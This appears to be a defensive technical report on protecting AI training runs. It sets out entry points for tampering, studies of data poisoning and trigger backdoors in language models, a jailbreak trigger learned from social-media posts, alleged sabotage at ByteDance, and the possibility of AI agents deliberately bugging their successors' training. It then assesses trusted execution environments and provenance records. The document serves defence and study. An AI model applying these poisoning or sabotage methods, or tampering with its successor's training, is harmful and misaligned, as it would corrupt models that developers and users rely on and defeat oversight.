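# How well confidential computing, immutable storage, signed model registries and credential-free environments protect AI training

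## How a training run can be attacked

Training a large AI model means running a long computation over an enormous collection of text, images or code. The computation adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts that material well. A shorter second phase, post-training, uses curated examples and feedback to turn the raw model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. The finished model depends on many things the developer handles along the way, including scraped web pages, files on disk, software packages, the memory of thousands of processors and saved copies of half-trained weights. A training-time attack is tampering with any of these before the model is released.

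Programmers who suspect tampering in ordinary software can read the code, but they cannot reliably check a model's weights this way. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that malicious training examples are absorbed into the model's learned behaviour and leave no obvious trace in the finished system. This is a strong reason to protect the training inputs and infrastructure rather than rely on inspecting the model at the end.

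### Six ways in

A training run begins with data collection, and the first entry point for an attacker is the source content. The developer's crawlers copy public web pages, code repositories and forum posts, so anybody who can post in those places can add to the training data without access to the developer's systems. At least one working example seems to have come about by accident. In a separate essay, Banerjee describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had filled the social network X with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its safety rules. Grok 4's developer trained the model on posts from X, and afterwards typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove its safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne also report a deliberate version, in which Pliny planted text in public code repositories that went into DeepSeek's R1 model, but Banerjee's essay mentions no evidence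 of secret poisoning of repositories, so Grok is the safer example. Material can also change at its web address after the developer has chosen it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large image dataset, in this way at about $60.

The second entry point is the storage that holds the collected material, in files that the training job will read for days or weeks. The same storage usually holds checkpoints, which are copies of the model and the optimizer's state, saved so that training can resume after a crash. Somebody with write access can replace a data file with a doctored one, or alter the latest checkpoint and wait for the job to restart from it. Banerjee and Aarne consider the crude versions easy to catch. Weights set to zero are easy to see, and random noise in the weights makes the model's error jump away from the logged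 curve. A few hundred extra documents in a data file would cause no such jump. Banerjee also suspects that developers in a hurry may skip the checks they could make.

The third entry point is code and packages: the developer's own training script and the open-source software it imports, some of which attackers may have taken over, as happened in 2026. A very small edit can do a lot of damage here. In its simplest form, each training step changes the weights θ by the rule

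θ ← θ − η · g

where g is the gradient, the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, and η is the size of the step. With a plus in place of the minus, every step makes the model worse.

An attacker who controls a machine in the cluster can also interfere with the running computation without changing any file on disk. Training is split across many GPUs. Each one computes a gradient from its own slice of the data, and a collective operation called the all-reduce sums these gradients so that every GPU applies the same update. The attacker can change a gradient in memory, or make one machine occasionally skip the all-reduce, so that the others wait for it and the whole job hangs.

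When training ends, the developer puts the finished model into a model registry, the catalogue an organisation uses to store, version and deploy its models. The registry is the fifth entry point, and it is open to a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the legitimate model's weights with the poisoned ones. Careful handling of the training data does not prevent this attack.

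Credentials, the sixth entry point, are the passwords, keys and access tokens that give access to the other five. An attacker doesn't need to steal one if an old login still works. In a Beijing criminal case, according to ITHome's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), a company moved one department's data to a new server cluster and told the staff that they no longer had permission to use the old one, which they all acknowledged. On 3 September 2024 an engineer surnamed Wang logged in to the old cluster with an account and password that the company had not disabled. Wang couldn't find the department's folder, opened the AI games department's folder instead, and ran a command to delete everything in it. The command ran for more than 17 hours before the operations staff traced and stopped it. It affected about 89 terabytes, including several models for generating 3D objects and their training data.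 The court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court rejected the appeal in June 2026.

### Sabotage and subversion

Wang's deletion was destructive and became obvious within a day, but other attackers want the run to finish. Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks by what the attacker wants from the model. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, while subversion makes it serve someone else's interests.

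They expect sabotage to be relatively easy to notice, since developers constantly test their models' performance. Banerjee's essay cautions that an attack can hurt a model in real use without lowering its benchmark scores, and that a developer who does see a drop may struggle to find the cause.

An attacker can subvert a model to different degrees. They might tilt it towards one political side, which evaluators can find by asking it about politics many times. A backdoor is harder to find because the model shows the hidden behaviour only when a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular phrase in the prompt. A tester who never types the phrase sees a normal model. Banerjee and Aarne treat secret loyalties as the most extreme form, in which a model works for the attacker's interests across many situations without needing a trigger. They judged that the models of their time lacked the abilities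 for this, but that models might acquire them in the near future.

Banerjee describes a trade-off that limits how useful a backdoor is to an attacker. If a coding model inserts security holes whenever it works on American software, the trigger fires so often that somebody would quite plausibly notice before release. If the model does so only when it reads an obscure variable name, it will pass the tests, but it will harm only projects that contain that name, and the attacker has to get the name into them.

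The usual way to plant a backdoor is poisoning, adding or altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Poisoning can also be used for sabotage without a backdoor, and an attacker who replaces the finished model file can install a backdoor without poisoning the developer's data. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between poisoning pretraining data and poisoning post-training data. Outsiders can supply poisoned pretraining data but can't control its effect, since filters may remove it and post-training may undo what the model learned from it. Poisoning post-training data mostly takes inside access, and an insider can study the filters first and write examples that pass them.

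Filters may not help much. Banerjee cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers told one model to prefer owls, had it produce only sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a copy of the same base model on those numbers. The copy came to prefer owls. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned samples even after the researchers gave it an exact description of the attack. If inspection can miss poisoned data even when the attack is known, it matters a good deal who could write to the dataset and when.

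### How little poison is enough

Until recently, researchers studying the poisoning of pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models seemed harder to poison because they train on more data. The largest model in the experiment described next was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker would have to insert 260 million tokens to control 0.1%.

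*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested the assumption. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They usually used about 20 tokens of data per parameter, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a fixed trigger string, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

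The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack did not work. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents amounted to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data.

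Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. Its success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly on their share of the data. A developer therefore cannot dilute the poison by collecting more data, and doing so gives an outsider more places to insert it.

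The backdoor in this result made the model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance and about the simplest hidden behaviour an attacker could choose. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against reading the result as proof that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complicated scheme for leaking data. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

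Two papers from 2026 bear on that last gap, and they support different conclusions. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes backdoors in models that write command-line instructions. The more effective of two poison designs left a backdoor that survived all of post-training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with poison making up 0.1% of the pretraining data and none added afterwards. The attack succeeded more often in larger models. Without the trigger, the poisoned models showed little sign of the backdoor. They produced the attacker's output in at most 0.06% of samples, and after pretraining their average benchmark score was within a point of the clean model's.

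*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) covers attacks with a different aim, in which comments are planted in public discussions to make a model favour one named thing over another. Before fine-tuning, a small model of 65 million parameters chose the favoured name 73.9% of the time at 0.1% poison, against 55.3% without poison. Fine-tuning removed most of this effect, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

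A plausible explanation is that a general preference shows up in ordinary conversation, where fine-tuning can push against it, while a rare trigger never comes up, so nothing trains it away. If that is right, post-training is a poor defence against the attacks that testing is also worst at finding. Still, 0.1% is roughly 600 times the share that 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter run. Different experiments showed that an attack can survive post-training and that a very small amount of poisoned data can be enough.

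### The ByteDance case

The experiments all concern data, but the most widely reported accusation of tampering inside a company is mostly about code. In August 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model, according to BBC News' *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* (2024). The company denied reports of more than $10 million in damage and said that its commercial operations, including its large language models, were unaffected. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance then sued the intern, surnamed Tian, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. It alleged that Tian had tampered with a research project's code in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how the team shared its resources.

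The court of first instance ordered Tian Keyu to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, but rejected the company's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

Tian admits to part of it. On a podcast on 12 October 2026, he said that another intern had been taking GPUs from colleagues and stopping their programs, and that complaints to the team's leader had had no effect. He had GPT write a program that stopped or froze that intern's jobs, about five times over about ten days. He denies touching anyone else's experiments and rejects the word "poisoning", as Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) reports.

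Several former colleagues, writing under their own names, published a different account on the day of the podcast. They allege that the sabotage ran from March to the end of July 2024 and hit two projects, the image generator LlamaGen and the video generator Goku. According to Huxiu's summary of their document, Tian added noise to the weights of a text encoder that LlamaGen relied on. He allegedly reversed an optimizer so that the model moved towards larger errors, and doubled the training step size while the logs still showed normal values. He also allegedly replaced the fixed seed for shuffling the data with the current time, so that nobody could replay a failed run, and made one machine very rarely, at random, skip synchronising with the others, which froze the job. The former colleagues say they found him out by chance on 30 July, when someone noticed altered data-loading code on one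 machine. By their account, the login records for that machine listed only its owner and Tian. When iFeng published its report, neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new material, and no court has endorsed it.

If the colleagues are even partly right, one intern with an ordinary account attacked the training through stored files, code and the running computation. The team knew for months that something was wrong, but kept looking for faults in the hardware, the data and the settings. Banerjee and Aarne exclude bugs in the training infrastructure from their report, though they call such attacks quite plausible, and they regard sabotage as the easier kind of attack to detect. The colleagues' story suggests that detecting sabotage requires working out that a person caused the damage, as well as noticing it.

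### Who the attackers are, and what a control can do

An intern is one kind of attacker. Sorting the others by their position relative to the training run is useful because that position determines which entry points they can reach first.

| Attacker | Starting position | Nearest entry points |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Can publish on the web, has no account with the developer | Source content; credentials, by deceiving staff |
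| Supplier | Provides packages, datasets or labelled examples | Code and packages; source content |
| Cloud operator | Runs the machines and the software beneath the job | Running computation; stored files |
| Insider | Has a legitimate account | Any of the six, depending on permissions |
| AI agent in the development system | Writes code and runs jobs for the developer's staff | Code and packages; stored files; credentials |

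Banerjee and Aarne give a different list of attackers (nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations) and think nation-states are the most likely to carry out such an attack. A state could be the attacker in any of the first four rows, since it can post poisoned pages, compromise a supplier, pressure a cloud company or recruit an employee.

The threat in the last row is the newest. Developers now use their own models to write training code and run experiments, and a model with goals of its own could tamper with the training of its successor. Anthropic has written that, in the worst case, its Claude models might deliberately insert bugs into code or design flawed experiments, making the next generation less safe. The company considers this unlikely for the models it had examined, and cites its pre-release audits as evidence. A model that did this would be an insider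 with legitimate access, and its harmful edits would be mixed in with many useful ones.

A control can help against any of these attackers by stopping tampering from succeeding, by detecting it, ideally before release, or by letting the developer recover a state known to be clean, such as an old checkpoint that the attacker could not have touched. A control that is useless for one of these purposes may be good for another. For example, preserving an exact copy of a poisoned dataset does not prevent the attack, but it may help the developer detect it. Banerjee notes that a developer who is sure of having the exact training data could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which might expose both the backdoor and its trigger. That would take a great deal of computation, and the developer might need to know what sort of misbehaviour to look for.

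The rest of the report examines four controls. Confidential computing runs the job inside trusted execution environments, parts of a processor that keep code and data isolated even from the machine's operator. Immutable storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a saved file for a set time. A signed model registry accepts and deploys only models whose cryptographic signatures match the files. Credential-free environments give each job a short-lived identity instead of stored passwords and keys, so any credentials an intruder steals soon expire.

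## How trusted execution environments protect a training job

When a developer trains a model on rented cloud machines, those machines run a hypervisor, software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines. An ordinary hypervisor can read and change the memory of every virtual machine it manages, so the cloud operator, or anyone else who controls it, could alter gradients during training. Encrypting the disks and the network doesn't prevent this, because the processors have to decrypt the data before they can train on it.

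Confidential computing protects a training job by running it inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the operating system outside a TEE cannot read its memory, nobody can attach a debugger to it, and it can produce a signed proof of the code it is running. The paper covers only the use of finished models, but a training job can use the same hardware and start in much the same way.

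Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected one application at a time and had little memory, so programmers had to write software specially for them. Newer CPUs can protect a whole virtual machine, with its own operating system and ordinary programs. This is called a confidential virtual machine. Intel's technology for it is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA released the first commercial GPU with a TEE in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The GPU's protection works only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU.

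### Starting the job

The hypervisor still starts the confidential virtual machine and gives it memory, but never receives the encryption key. The CPU uses a separate temporary key for each confidential virtual machine. Its memory controller encrypts data written to the memory chips and decrypts data read back, so an operator who dumps the memory gets ciphertext.

During the boot, the hardware keeps a record of what it loads. It computes a cryptographic hash of each component, which is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the component changes, and folds the hash into a protected register:

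R ← H(R ‖ H(c))

Here c is the component (the operating system kernel, for example), H is the hash function, R is the register's value, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The register's final value is the measurement. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so an attacker who boots a tampered kernel cannot later overwrite the register with the genuine kernel's value.

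The GPU has its own start-up process, which Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed for the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. NVIDIA publishes few details, so they worked from its patents, its open-source drivers and their own experiments. Several small processors on the GPU boot one after another, with signature checks to ensure that each runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA. The GPU then raises a firewall that blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read every position in the 16-megabyte block of addresses through which a host normally reaches the registers. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 positions still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what most registers do.

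Next, the GPU driver inside the confidential virtual machine and the GPU's firmware carry out a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can watch. From this secret they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. On an H100, 32 of these keys protect bulk data transfers.

The virtual machine now has a private connection to something that behaves like a GPU, and attestation establishes what it is. An attestation is a hardware-signed statement of a TEE's measurement, which a remote party can check. The CPU signs one for the virtual machine, and the GPU signs another containing up to 64 hashes of its firmware and settings. NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each GPU at the factory, and the GPU combines this secret with its firmware measurements to derive the key that signs its attestation. A chain of certificates links that key to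 NVIDIA's root certificate.

A verifier checks the certificate chain, checks with NVIDIA whether any of the certificates have been revoked, and compares the hashes with a list of approved values from NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a remote service, run by NVIDIA, that checks the CPU's and the GPU's evidence together.

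The GPU's report covers NVIDIA's firmware and settings. The developer's own kernel and training code can appear only in the virtual machine's measurement, and only if the machine measured them. If the training script arrives from a shared folder an hour after boot, the launch measurement is the same whatever the script contains.

Attestation by itself doesn't stop a bad machine from running. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), the driver blocks work until a "ready" flag is set. The attestation software sets this flag after a successful check, but users can also set it by hand, so a customer can skip the check and run jobs on an unverified GPU.

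A key service controls access to the training data and any starting weights by holding the keys that decrypt them. The developer gives the service a policy that lists the acceptable measurements. The confidential virtual machine sends the service its attestation, usually including a public key that it has just generated. If the measurement is on the list, the service encrypts the keys so that only this machine can open them. A hostile host can still boot an altered image, but the image will have a different measurement, so the service will withhold the keys and the image cannot decrypt the data or weights.

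NVIDIA says this exchange typically happens once, at start-up. That may be enough for a short job, but a training run can last for weeks, and a measurement taken at launch cannot show whether someone took over the virtual machine later. NVIDIA's release notes recommend regular attestation, which would detect a GPU that had restarted in the wrong mode, but not necessarily malware that entered the virtual machine after launch.

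### Running the job and saving its work

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one training step in this system. The confidential virtual machine assembles a batch of examples, encrypts it and sends it over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-on devices. The GPU decrypts the batch and computes a gradient. The GPUs then exchange gradients over NVLink, NVIDIA's faster connection between GPUs, and update their weights.

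A GPU cannot read the private memory of a confidential virtual machine, so the driver places encrypted data in a shared area, called the bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches it from there over PCIe. The host can read and write to this buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) point out in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that encryption alone would not prevent tampering, because an attacker who flips bits in the ciphertext can introduce silent errors, even though they cannot choose the result. Random errors might be enough for someone trying to sabotage training.

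NVIDIA therefore uses AES-GCM, an encryption method that attaches a tag to every message. The receiver recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key and rejects the message if the two tags differ. Each side also keeps a counter that increases with every message and is used in the encryption. If the host records a batch and sends it again later, the check fails because the receiver's counter has increased. The counter also makes identical batches look different once encrypted. Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, can also encrypt the PCIe link directly and do without the bounce buffer, if the CPU supports it.

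GPUs must apply the same protection many times when they exchange gradients. In the common ring all-reduce, each GPU cuts its gradient into chunks and passes them round a circle. With three GPUs, the first encrypts its chunk a₀ and sends it to the second, which checks the tag, decrypts the chunk, adds its own chunk a₁, encrypts the sum and sends it to the third. After two rounds each GPU holds the complete sum for one chunk, and two more rounds distribute the sums to all three. Lee and colleagues assume that an attacker can read and write the traffic on NVLink, so in their account the gradients are in plaintext only inside the GPUs, though not all NVIDIA hardware confines plaintext in this way.

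A checkpoint travels in the other direction. The GPU encrypts the weights and optimizer state and puts them in the bounce buffer, and the confidential virtual machine copies and decrypts them. Software in the virtual machine must then protect the checkpoint. Gu and colleagues describe the usual practice, in which the virtual machine encrypts files before sending them to an untrusted disk or network card. If a script writes an unencrypted checkpoint to the operator's storage, the operator can read the model even though the TEE has worked as designed.

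Encrypting checkpoints doesn't stop the host from substituting an older one. If the job crashes, the host could return last week's file instead of last night's, and the old file would still decrypt correctly. To detect this, the developer needs a record of which checkpoint is newest, stored where the host cannot alter it.

### Where the data is in plaintext

The weights sit unencrypted in an H100's memory while it works on them. NVIDIA accepts this because the memory chips are in the same sealed package as the processor. To tap them, an attacker would have to open the package and probe its internal wiring, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and very likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA does not claim to defend against such attacks. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU, has its memory chips outside the package, and its hardware encrypts traffic to and from them, according to the release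 notes.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says that data stays encrypted in GPU memory as well, but the encrypted paths it then lists are the PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink. The memory inside the package is better described as "isolated" than "encrypted".

Hopper and Blackwell differ most in the connections between GPUs. In a server with eight Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode assigns all eight, along with the four switches that connect them, to one confidential virtual machine. Traffic over NVLink is unencrypted, so the customer has to trust the switches too. NVIDIA says it left out NVLink encryption to improve performance, and that attestation in this mode measures the switches as well as the GPUs. According to a reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum,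 a physical attack could expose this traffic, but the attacker would need equipment that can decode a proprietary protocol and would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice.

Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic, and NVIDIA says it protects the traffic's confidentiality and integrity. If the GPUs encrypt from end to end, a switch only forwards ciphertext, so the customer doesn't have to trust the switch with the gradients. The switch could still drop messages and stall the job.

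| Location | Hopper, eight GPUs | Blackwell, eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| PCIe link | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink links | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| NVLink switches | Trusted and attested | Forward ciphertext |
| GPU memory | Plaintext inside the package | Plaintext inside the package |

NVIDIA's white paper described NVLink encryption for eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, but the release notes of the same month listed support for only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine. A user later reported in another developer forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that it worked on eight B200 GPUs with a newer driver. Asad and Grunseid trained models on such a server in 2026, with a 10 to 13% loss of speed.

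A similar gap seems to exist for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. NVIDIA names Rubin among the platforms that support confidential computing. It presents the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as a single security domain that includes the connections between them. However, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which lists validated hardware for one of its software designs, Confidential Containers, includes the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 with AMD or Intel CPUs, but not Rubin or NVIDIA's own Vera CPU. A developer planning a Rubin run should ask NVIDIA which software configuration it supports today, since that isn't clear from the product page.

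According to NVIDIA, the Rubin switches can carry out part of an all-reduce, which reduces the traffic by up to half. If this function is available in confidential mode, the switches would have to read gradients in plaintext to add them, and customers would have to trust the switches again, as on Hopper.

Large training runs need far more than eight GPUs, or even 72, so they use many protected machines connected by a network. Ordinarily a network card can read a GPU's memory directly, through a feature called GPUDirect RDMA, but NVIDIA's 2025 release notes list this as incompatible with confidential computing. The gradients have to pass through the confidential virtual machine instead, where software must encrypt them for the network. Rubin systems have network cards with hardware that can encrypt GPU traffic leaving the rack.

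Each machine also has to pass attestation before it joins. The all-reduce adds up the gradients, so a single rogue machine that sends g₁ + δ instead of its true gradient g₁ shifts the result by δ for the whole cluster. Network encryption would not prevent this, because it protects gradients in transit but does not check whether they are correct. The developer should therefore withhold the keys for the gradient exchange from any machine that has not passed attestation.

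### What the customer still has to trust

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that could break the protection if it were faulty or malicious. Confidential computing removes the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the operator's administrators from this base. It also removes the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that normally lets technicians control the whole server. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, this controller can read only anonymous information about the card's health.

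The customer still has to trust:

- Intel or AMD, for the processor, its firmware and the keys that sign its attestations.
- NVIDIA, for the GPU, its firmware, its signing keys and the services that supply approved hashes and report revoked certificates.
- The NVLink switches and the wiring between them, on Hopper servers with eight GPUs.
- Everything inside the confidential virtual machine, including the operating system, the drivers, the open-source packages and the training script.
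- The verifier and the key service, along with anyone who can change their policies.

Much of this is hard for the customer to inspect. Most of NVIDIA's confidential-computing firmware is closed, and Gu and colleagues could not determine how well one of the six data paths they studied was protected, because the software was proprietary. On another path, the contents of commands to the GPU were encrypted, but most of the accompanying metadata was not. A host could change some of this metadata, which might cause commands to run out of order, twice or not at all. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) thinks the biggest problem with relying on TEEs is that the hardware is hard to audit.

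The confidential virtual machine is the largest item and probably the weakest. It holds the code and data before they reach the GPU and has full authority to configure the GPU, so an attacker who gets into it doesn't need to defeat NVIDIA's protections. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers on security flaws in AMD's and Intel's versions. But an attacker may not need a processor flaw, because a modern training job imports a large amount of software that other people wrote.

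### Which entry points isolation closes

Confidential computing was built to stop attacks on the running computation. It prevents a hostile hypervisor from reading the weights or changing a gradient in memory, and on Blackwell it also prevents undetected changes to gradients in transit between GPUs. The host can still switch the job off, disconnect the network or reset a GPU, because NVIDIA and the CPU makers treat denial of service by the host as out of scope. An operator can therefore still sabotage a run by making it slow and unreliable, but changing what the model learns is much harder.

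Trusted execution environments do not protect a training job from poisoned source data. A few hundred poisoned web pages pass through attestation, encryption and key release like any other data, and if they contain a backdoor, even a perfectly protected job will train it into the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit with a weather report: a trusted computer can ensure that a program really fetched the report from a certain website, but cannot ensure that the report was accurate.

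Isolation helps protect stored files if the developer encrypts them, attaches tags that reveal any change, and gives the keys only to attested machines. The training job can then detect any change the storage operator makes to a data file. These measures do not stop an employee who adds poisoned examples before encryption, or anyone with permission to create new encrypted files. They also do not prevent the operator from deleting the files.

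Whether a trusted execution environment catches tampering with code or packages depends on when the tampering happens. If the developer puts the training script and its packages into the measured image, and someone later changes the sign of an update in the script, the measurement will change and the key service won't release the keys. This would stop an ordinary colleague who edits shared code, as the former ByteDance intern allegedly did. But if a package was already malicious when the developer built the image, the approved measurement will include it, and the hardware will start the image, give it the data and shield it from the cloud operator. Proof of which code and data went into a model is useful for investigating afterwards, but somebody still has to find out that the code was bad.

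Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss a partial answer from a RAND report on protecting model weights from theft. For the most dangerous models, RAND calls for the code inside the TEE to be fixed in advance, audited and signed. But auditors concerned with theft look for ways that weights could leak. A package could slightly alter the gradients without leaking anything, so auditors would also have to check the code's mathematics to catch training-time attacks.

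A TEE protects the finished model from the host only until the job exports it. After that, somebody with access to the model registry can swap the model for another file. Whoever deploys the model could detect the swap by checking a signature made inside the TEE.

Isolation also partly protects credentials. The cloud operator cannot read access tokens out of the virtual machine's memory, and a job that obtains its keys through attestation doesn't need a password in a configuration file. But someone who stole the login of an engineer who can edit the key service's policy could add a malicious image's measurement to the approved list, and that image would then pass every check.

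Confidential computing protects best against the cloud operator and outsiders who have broken into the operator's systems. It offers little protection against a supplier whose package the developer has chosen to install. Employees and AI agents who write the training code also work inside the boundary, so the hardware runs their sabotaged code the same way it runs their ordinary code.

### What the host can no longer see

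Security teams sometimes look for malware from outside a virtual machine, using a monitor in the hypervisor that an intruder inside the machine cannot easily switch off. Confidential computing prevents such a monitor from reading the machine's memory. This protects the weights from a hostile operator, but it also keeps an honest operator from finding a malicious package there. The operator can still see patterns of memory access, as Gloria Z notes, and the amount and destination of network traffic. That might reveal a package that sends data to a strange address, but probably not one that poisons the model and sends nothing.

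Developers also lose some of their tools. NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiling program still ran but no longer traced GPU work, and that the standard GPU timers could return negative durations. They had to use another clock and trace the CPU's side of its communication with the GPU.

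With fewer measurements from the GPUs, a team would probably take longer to tell a sabotaged job from a badly configured one. This could matter in a case like the one alleged at ByteDance, where a machine occasionally failed to synchronise and the team spent months looking for technical faults. NVIDIA offers a development mode that keeps the encryption on and restores the performance counters, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation. A team whose keys are released only to GPUs that pass attestation would have to investigate on a copy of the job, using data it is willing to expose, and a rare, random fault might not appear in the copy.

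The remaining option is to put monitoring software inside the confidential virtual machine. The developer has to include the software in the measured image and send its reports out through a channel that does not expose the training data. Because the software runs beside the packages it monitors, a malicious package that gains administrator rights in the virtual machine could switch it off or falsify its reports.

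## Proving which data and code produced a model

An attested job that trains on poisoned data produces a poisoned model with a valid attestation. The attestation covers the training data, the settings and any packages that arrive after launch only if the job hashes them and adds the hashes to what the hardware signs.

A developer can easily leave the training data out of the measurement. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) runs ordinary Python programs inside SGX, Intel's older type of TEE, using a tool called Gramine. The developer gives Gramine a list of the files the program may open. Gramine hashes "trusted" files into the measurement and checks them again when the program reads them, but it lets the program open "allowed" files without any check. If the developer lists the training script as trusted and the data folder as allowed, somebody can replace every file in the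 folder without changing the measurement.

### Building the record

The developer can close this gap with a provenance record, a signed statement of which inputs and steps produced a file. For a model, the record links the hash of the finished weights to hashes of everything used to produce them.

The dataset is usually the largest input. A single hash of the whole dataset would reveal that something had changed but not where. Developers can instead cut the data into chunks, or shards, and arrange their hashes in a Merkle tree. With four shards D₁ to D₄ and a hash function H, the tree is:

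h₁ = H(D₁), h₂ = H(D₂), h₃ = H(D₃), h₄ = H(D₄)

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

Suppose the developer approves the dataset and records the root, and a colleague then adds a few poisoned documents to the third shard. This table uses invented two-character codes in place of real hashes, which are much longer.

| Hash | Approved data | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 7a | 7a |
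| h₂ | c4 | c4 |
| h₃ | 19 | e8 |
| h₄ | 5d | 5d |
| h₁₂ | b0 | b0 |
| h₃₄ | 36 | 92 |
| root | f1 | 4c |

The job computes 4c instead of the expected f1, and can stop before training begins. An investigator who has the approved tree can then compare hashes from the top down. h₁₂ matches, so the first two shards are intact. h₃₄ does not match, and below it only h₃ differs, so the third shard has changed. With about a million shards, the search would go down only 20 levels.

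The tree also makes it easy to check one shard by itself. Anyone who has D₃, h₄ and h₁₂ can recompute the root, so the developer can prove to an auditor that D₃ belongs to the approved dataset without handing over the other three shards.

The record has to cover the other inputs as well. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose that the developer publish one combined hash before training begins:

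C = H( H(specification) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(w₀) )

The specification describes the model's architecture and one complete training step, and w₀ is the set of starting weights. The developer should also record the exact version of the code and its packages, the configuration, and the random seed. The seed determines, among other things, the order in which the job reads the data, and a different order would produce different weights. A job that compared its seed with a signed configuration when it started would have caught the altered seed alleged in the ByteDance case.

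The job also has to hash the same bytes it trains on. If it hashes a file and later reopens it for training, the host can swap the file in between. Duddu and colleagues avoid this by hashing each file as the program reads it into memory.

When training ends, the job hashes the final weights and signs everything together, using a key that it generated inside the TEE:

record = Sign( C, code version, configuration, seed, H(final weights) )

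The attestation covers the matching public key, so a verifier can tell that the signature came from a genuine TEE running the approved software. The verifier then compares each hash in the record with a list of approved values.

A large run may crash and restart many times, so it needs a chain of records, one for each stretch of training. Each record can list the checkpoint that the stretch started from as an input and the checkpoint it saved as an output. The chain will expose a host that substitutes an older checkpoint, provided the host cannot also hide the newest records.

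### Systems that sign such records

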